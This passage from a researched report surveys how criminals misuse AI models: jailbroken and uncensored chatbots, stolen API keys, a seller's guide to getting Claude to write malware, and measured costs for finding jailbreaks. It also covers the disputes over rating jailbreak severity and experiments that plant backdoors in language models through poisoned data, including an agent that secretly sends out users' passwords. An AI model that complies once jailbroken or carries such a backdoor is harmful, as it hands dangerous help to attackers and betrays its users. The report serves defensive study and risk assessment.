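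That may be why Check Point's analysts partly disagree with Bitsight about what skilled attackers do. They regard the forum debates about commercial, jailbroken and self-hosted models as typical of less skilled users. They think more advanced attackers combine all of these, using a commercial model for most of the work and an open-weight or uncensored one where the commercial provider would refuse. Bitsight's mention counts can't show which view is right, because someone who starts to discuss GLM may still be using Claude.

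Both approaches still require skill, and forum members have started hiring for it. BI.ZONE saw developers looking for specialists to train their uncensored models further on malware code and detailed accounts of attacks. Since January 2026, analysts at the security company Sophos have seen more offers to employ or work with people who can use AI on others' behalf, including advertisements for prompt engineers, according to *AI in the underground*.

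### Stolen keys and resold access

A program usually needs an API key, a long password sent with each request, to use a commercial model. The provider bills the key's owner, so someone who steals a key can use the best models at the owner's expense. Any abuse also appears in the provider's records under the owner's name.

Criminals now look for these keys deliberately. Check Point describes an operation, active since September 2025, that broke into more than 900 systems and searched their configuration files for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and six other AI services. Others sell access, either through shared accounts or as brokers. Sophos saw two such sellers, both new to the forums, quickly attract interest and endorsements, although it did not check whether their goods were real.

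One tool that Bitsight found on a restricted forum runs entirely on stolen keys. The seller provides a control panel but no model. The buyer enters the keys, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of websites, which an AI agent then searches for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, based on the seller's own dashboard, but Bitsight could not verify these figures.

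Resold access can be very cheap. One reseller advertised GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. A reseller paying the official price could not stay in business at that rate. This one might have been using stolen keys, running the model on its own or someone else's hardware, or supplying a cheaper model under the same name, and a customer would have trouble telling which. Some sellers supply nothing. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams during 2026, mostly fake offers of access to Claude.

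This trade is a more immediate danger to companies that use AI than most jailbreaks, because a company can be a victim without running its own chatbot. A stolen account may also contain confidential files and earlier conversations. Rapid7 and Bitsight recommend protecting AI keys as carefully as cloud account passwords. Spending limits and alerts would also help, since a sudden large bill may be the first sign that a key has leaked.

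### From a tutorial to a product in 100 days

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (2026), Etay Maor of Cato Networks follows a single seller over several months. The account begins on 13 March 2026, when a new member of a Russian-language criminal forum, who claimed long experience, posted a free guide to getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. It described six techniques and named several other models to try if Claude refused. The last resort was an uncensored open-weight model on a rented server, at $3 an hour. The guide also told readers where to buy a Claude key for $4.

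The poster said openly that they wanted to build a reputation. Other members replied, and one confirmed in technical detail that the methods worked. On 21 June, 100 days after the first post, the same person announced an automated service that looks for weaknesses in websites. The service used 14 conventional scanning tools, along with Claude Opus 4.8 to handle the most serious findings and GLM-5 to write the reports. The seller promised a finished report in less than ten minutes.

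Maor slightly overstates the facts by calling this a commercially deployed platform. The first 50 testers got free access, the seller was still looking for partners to help make money from it, and Maor reports no sales. The 100 days are also the time between two announcements. The seller claimed to already earn a living from these techniques and could have started building the service well before March.

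The case still helps explain how prompts become products. The free guide served as advertising, and the replies let its author test the methods in public. The guide also gave Anthropic more than three months' notice of techniques the seller would build a business on.

### What buyers get for their money

Positive Technologies examined the leaked source code of a "hacking AI" service that used the WormGPT name. The service ran on Mistral-7B, a small and free open-weight model. The operator gave the model standing instructions to play an AI without restrictions, and the model based its answers on public articles about computer security. The service advertised port scanning (checking which services a computer exposes to the network) and the production of viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

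Buyers like these are easy to cheat. Security specialists told Ведомости that some customers don't know similar models are freely available, and that someone who has bought a tool for crime is unlikely to ask the police for help with a refund. Buyers also risk exposure. The security company SOCRadar reported that in February 2026 a forum user claimed to have published the customer database of another site that used the WormGPT name, with the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 users. SOCRadar thinks such sites are either wrappers or scams.

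Even the real products perform poorly at the most demanding tasks. BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a tool that was ready to use. The best programs had a sensible structure, but important parts failed, and the worst didn't start. Code that forum members got from jailbroken public models also mostly failed, though an experienced attacker could sometimes assemble the fragments into something that worked. It is hard to know how much of this failure is due to the models, because the people who rely on ready-made jailbreaks are mostly beginners, who would struggle to correct any model's code.

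The tools did somewhat better in tests by Palo Alto Networks. WormGPT 4 wrote a program to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT, a free rival with a claimed 500-plus registered users, wrote a convincing phishing email in a bank's name. The researchers said that the encryption program still needed manual work to get past ordinary defences. But a phishing email only has to persuade a person, so even a weak uncensored model is a real threat for phishing.

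Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that forum members had succeeded in using criminal chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. Most posts about them were requests for free access, speculation, or complaints about the results. When the apparent developers of one much-publicised product closed it, they wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

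### What the counts measure

Flashpoint, another threat-intelligence company, reported that criminal discussion of AI rose by 1,500% between November and December 2025, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity*. The increase coincides with the start of the surge that BI.ZONE linked to new models. A rise in discussion does not mean that AI crime grew by as much. Growth figures like these, including Bitsight's three quarters, also depend heavily on the starting month.

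The companies that publish the figures also sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues argue that this gives them a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. BI.ZONE's claim that targeted attacks using AI nearly doubled in 2025 and then tripled in early 2026 could help it sell its services, and it would need a published method to be convincing. Its finding that the criminals' tools mostly don't work deserves more trust, because it gives customers less reason to buy protection.

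Hughes and colleagues, who work at universities, provide the best independent check on the companies' reports. They agree that forum members are very interested in jailbreaks, but found that discussion of specialised criminal chatbots had been declining since early 2024. Bitsight's count for brands such as WormGPT and FraudGPT also fell slightly, by 8.7%. Red Security reported a threefold rise in ready-made services, but its category included many tools other than chatbots, and it counted advertisements, which can increase even while buyers lose interest.

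The academic study is also limited, because it covers only forums that anyone can join. The study argues that if criminals had found something that worked well, guides and tools based on it would normally have appeared there. This is reasonable for methods that people want to sell, but less so for an attacker who works alone. Check Point describes one who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a way around the refusals that worked for the rest of the campaign. Counting forum posts would not have revealed this, which researchers learned from records they recovered from the attacker's own servers.

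Prices may be a better measure than mentions, at least for some kinds of abuse. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude images of real women at $1 each, or 90 for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices as a rough test of the safeguards on image generators, since customers pay only while they can't easily make the images themselves.

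## Tests of what a working jailbreak costs

Making jailbreaks under controlled conditions and recording the cost is a better guide to how hard they are to make than prices on criminal forums, where many buyers are beginners and some of the products don't work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, did this in June and July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It ran the same attacks against Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

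### How FAR.AI counted jailbreaks

The researchers started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and public forums. They avoided copying prompts word for word because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known ones. The components fit together in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

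The team then attached the combinations to 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. In the last round, the team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. This is a narrower sense of "universal" than usual, because a jailbreak that worked only for explosives would still qualify.

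Software judged whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the software had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The published success counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues think this drop in quality offers little protection, because newer work suggests that it disappears as models become more capable.

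### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also much more likely to work in three or more areas. But they mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert was exploiting known weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones. Defenders can therefore use cheap random testing to find weak areas, but it will badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do there.

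The costs of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply that the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable, and gains little from finding ten versions of the same idea.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first reliable jailbreak. They multiplied the price of one attempt by the number of attempts per combination and by the number of combinations an attacker would expect to try, with a correction for near-duplicates. They assumed that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs a full test of about 100 requests only on the promising ones.

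| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | None found |

An attacker who skipped the quick check and gave every combination the full test would pay much more, for example $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok. Changing assumptions like this one altered the costs but never the order of the models.

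The simple averages and the adjusted estimates are easy to confuse. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), treats cyberattacks as Grok's weakest area, at a cost of $24. The adjusted estimate is $206, the highest of the four areas where the search succeeded. The announcement also presents $58 as enough for an attack that works in every area. The paper doesn't support this, since no combination was universal for biology on Grok 4.5 and the random jailbreaks tended to work in only one area.

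Biology was the only area where the random search failed on all four models. Grok's biology safeguards had improved since the previous version, Grok 4.3, for which the expert's combinations had included ten universal biology jailbreaks. But the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, so a developer can strengthen one area while leaving others as weak as before, or weaker.

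All these costs exclude the attacker's own time and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and its list of components, so comparing them with the $50 a month that WormGPT 4 cost in late 2025 would be misleading. The differences between models are more informative. If Claude refuses a request, an attacker can take it to Grok, so strong safeguards on one model do little to protect information that a less protected one will also provide. Strong safeguards matter most for abilities that the less protected models lack.

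### Why "none found" is not "none exist"

The zeros for Claude and GPT come from a small sample of a very large pool. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the whole pool would work. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the pool could still contain hundreds of thousands of working combinations.

Timm and colleagues used the same rule to calculate a minimum cost. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. They give the same figure for every model and area where the search failed, including biology on Grok. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any model, and it can't be used to judge whether Claude or GPT is better protected.

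FAR.AI's pool also included only attacks fixed in advance, leaving out those that use the target's answers to improve the next attempt. These adaptive attacks cost more to run but work better against strong safeguards. In the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, fixed rewrites almost always failed, but Franco still concluded that both models were "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." Gleave reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article co-written by the head of FAR.AI.

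### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures the difficulty of a jailbreak in hours of expert work. In April 2026 its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The jailbreak got the model to give hacking advice, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute also jailbroke Fable 5, which took hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

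FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months after the institute did, and none of its 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak. The two results are not a clean comparison of methods, because the institute reports what it finds and OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the meantime. But they show why $14,200 should not be read as the price of breaking a well-defended model. Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200, not counting computing costs or the expert's years of practice.

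The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's testing team, says the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. The comparison applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, although UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) makes the improvement sound general. The institute also found that safeguards varied between models and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities.

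Protection also varies by subject. Davies gives about five hours for a jailbreak that allows biological misuse and 10 minutes for one that produces other harmful content. This fits FAR.AI's finding that biology was the hardest area to jailbreak. Developers have put particular effort into preventing biological misuse, and a product that resists those jailbreaks may still be easy to jailbreak for fraud or harassment.

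Better attack methods can reduce these times even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its latest defences and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. A month later the AI Security Institute published a new automated method for finding jailbreaks in models whose parameters are private. CNAS credits this method with making jailbreaks once again easier to find. A defender should therefore treat a figure such as "seven hours" as a result for one model, one team and one date.

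FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but its published prices are for models that were current in July 2026. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December, is newer and covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The tracker doesn't estimate the cost of a jailbreak, so it can't be used to check whether the gap FAR.AI measured has narrowed.

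### The dispute over Fable 5

Defenders need to know how much a jailbreak helps an attacker as well as how hard it is to find, since one that is easy to find can be almost useless. The US government faced this question in June 2026. Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

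Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what the researchers had found. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Outside experts could say little without seeing the details, and on 26 June CNAS still described the severity as contested.

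Most of what has come out since supports Anthropic. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a commentary arguing that the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on only a handful of models. The jailbreak might also still have gotten more dangerous results out of Fable 5, even though weaker models could find the same flaws.

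### Anthropic's severity scale

When it restored access, Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating such cases, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

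Assessors add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the assessment ends. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level given by the total, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

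Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of free software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, and the assessors would have gone on to the other axes.

If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

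By this logic, a jailbreak can become less severe while it goes unused. It can become more severe again if it still works on the next model, because it then gives access to the new model's capabilities. A defender who keeps a list of known jailbreaks would have to rate them again whenever a more capable model comes out, as well as when somebody finds a new prompt.

The discoverability axis directly measures how widely a jailbreak circulates. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential. Posting a private jailbreak on Reddit could therefore raise its score from zero to the maximum, even if the prompt stays the same.

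However, being publicly shared isn't enough to earn a high rating. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because any beginner's tutorial contains the same material.

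The discoverability score is weak because it depends on what defenders know. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence may score zero even if a criminal group found it months earlier and told nobody.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people use the first axis. It published the draft right after a dispute in which it had argued that the jailbreak was minor. On its scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets the lowest level. The rule is sensible, since there is little point in treating freely available information as an emergency. But whoever chooses the comparison tools strongly influences the result, so it would help if someone other than the model's developer did the rating.

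CNAS had proposed something similar a few days earlier. It wanted two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to set up a process for reproducing reported jailbreaks, testing them on other companies' models and rating their severity. This would have addressed the main problem in the Fable 5 case, where the public had to choose between the developer's account and the government's.

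### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released the first version of a scale meant for the whole industry. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the scale is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An earlier CNAS scale used some of the same ideas but wasn't limited to cyberattacks.

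| What assessors consider | CNAS, June 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many uses the jailbreak has | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How much effort or skill it takes to use | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
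| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | Depth | No separate axis | No separate axis |

The Forum scores each of its four components from zero to three. It combines the first two into a severity rating and the other two into a likelihood rating, then adds these for a final rating from low to critical. Rating severity and likelihood separately is useful because they call for different responses. If a jailbreak is severe but hard to find, the developer may have time to build a proper fix. If it is less severe but already on public forums, blocking the known versions quickly may matter more.

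The Forum also gives capability gain more weight. On Anthropic's scale, a zero for capability gain ends the assessment, while any higher score counts as one of four in the total. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little can't be rated critical just because it circulates widely. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could without safeguards.

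Developers still need to address a jailbreak that gets a zero, and the Forum recommends doing so through ordinary usage policies and security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better attack than the person could buy.

Controlled tests could be most useful for scoring ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes a great deal of paid model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. FAR.AI's $58 search on Grok would fall between these scores, since its components came mostly from public sources but somebody still had to combine and test them. Estimates like FAR.AI's could help assessors assign the middle scores more consistently, as long as they also allowed for the attacker's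 skill and software.

The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its ratings before then. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cyberattacks, so neither scale could be used to rate the chemical, nuclear and explosives jailbreaks that FAR.AI found.

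## Experiments on how much poisoned data a model needs

Most experiments since late 2025 have found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their percentage of the training data, although the number needed varies enormously with the behaviour the attacker wants. Before then, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, but 260 million for one trained on 260 billion.

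In a poisoning experiment, researchers add a known amount of poisoned text to a clean dataset, usually at random positions, and train a model on the mixture. To test for a backdoor, they compare the model's answers to similar prompts with and without the trigger. Careful researchers also train a model on clean data alone, to check whether the trigger causes odd behaviour by itself, and repeat each run several times, because chance affects the results. In pretraining, each repetition means training another model from scratch, so many published figures come from three runs or only one.

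### From a percentage to a number

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in pretraining data can survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false fact.

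All the attacks except the one for harmful requests had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish backdoor was the most effective, working on up to 100% of prompts. It still clearly worked when the researchers reduced the poisoned data to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put medical misinformation into the same small percentage of a model's training data, 0.001%. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have noticed the increase in harmful answers.

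Zhang and colleagues reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and they couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

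The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless but easy to measure during pretraining. The researchers measured it using perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of each dataset gives the poisoned share:

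| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The share fell by a factor of almost 22, but the attack worked about equally well. (The paper's abstract gives 6 billion tokens as the smallest dataset. This matches the half-length runs of the smallest model, where the share was 0.007%.)

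The older results fit this pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a million poisoned tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 and failed with 168,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote different kinds of documents.

One likely reason for the pattern is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model has to update its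 parameters on poisoned data a certain number of times before the backdoor works.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) also provide some independent support in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, although they don't discuss it. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a rival, and set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. At 0.001%, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much poison.

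Two models trained on similar amounts of poison had similar shifts in preference, even though the larger one was trained on 11 times as much clean text. Both were trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, a dose of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000, a dose of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Other pairs match less well, so the number of poisoned tokens is probably not the whole explanation.

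The percentage of training data that is poisoned is still a sensible measure for attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how a model's general quality declines as that percentage rises in its pretraining data. Nothing in the backdoor experiments suggests that 250 documents would noticeably affect general quality.

### More complex behaviours

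The figure of 250 documents applies to one very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues asked whether more complex behaviours would need more data, and whether their results would hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters, which include the leading commercial models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. The models were agents that typed commands into a computer, and the backdoor made them run a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. They compared a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, with one that could turn up in a victim's ordinary work.

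Each agent got 32 tries at every prompt. The table shows how often at least one try triggered the attack, and the success rate for a single try. All figures are averages of three runs on the finished agents.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
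| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figures make sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger. The lower figures are better for estimating the danger of a single task. Both sets of figures come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. With the other, the best result in the table would have been 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

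These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor failed completely at all three sizes, and with 2,500 it succeeded on 0% to 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. The documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained much less text than the 250 in the earlier study. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that had been enough to make models produce gibberish. The more complex behaviour therefore needed far more poisoned data, whether measured in documents or tokens.

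It isn't clear how much more, because Hu and colleagues had the resources for only one run at each of the lower doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model had averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many documents, although it was also trained on more clean text in those runs. Results this erratic can't establish a minimum dose, and they weaken the researchers' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable, which is based mostly on the runs at 0.1%.

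### Whether the poison survives later training

The 250-document result describes models straight after pretraining, before the further training that a commercial developer would give them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter model on examples of the correct behaviour, the success rate of their language-switching backdoor fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%.

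This test favoured the defender because the new examples showed the model answering German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor had taught. A developer who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't choose examples so precisely. Further pretraining on clean data also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

The same explanation may apply to the one attack that failed in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their jailbreak backdoor taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which safety training teaches it to refuse. The trigger still had an effect after safety training, but it often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers. In earlier work on "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training. They had planted theirs by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so the backdoors may have been stronger from the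 start.

The backdoors in the agents trained by Hu and colleagues survived three further stages of training on clean data. Fine-tuning made the attack easier to trigger. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after the first round of fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the low initial rate to the pretrained model not having learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who checked for this backdoor only before fine-tuning could therefore have missed most of its effect.

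Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference for one company, but the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. At a dose of 0.1%, fine-tuning reduced the shift in the largest model from 19.0 points to 2.6.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say that either is wrong. One planted a command behind a trigger, and the other planted a general preference with no trigger. They also used different fine-tuning data, and the largest model in one had three times as many parameters as the largest in the other. Zhang and colleagues had found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the effects of this kind of attack do not always fade.

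Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the type of later training. In tests on software-engineering agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data greatly weakened backdoors, but that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, could preserve or even strengthen what remained. Developers usually do reinforcement learning last, so they would need to test for backdoors again afterwards.

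### How many examples fine-tuning takes

Planting a backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to plant the language-switching backdoor. In all three cases, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%. They got a similar result when they taught Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

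The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results that predicts the success rate from the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to about 34. The exact values are unreliable, since the researchers warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, but they show that a hundredfold increase in clean data gave little protection.

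The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the developer changes nothing else. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the rate. An attacker usually doesn't know this setting, so they would have to prepare more examples than the minimum.

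The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed about ten times as many to make an agent secretly send out a user's passwords while doing its normal work. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when they made up almost half the data, but success became common from about 1,000.

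Near that boundary, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The usual measure of training progress was almost identical for all four, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing unusual.

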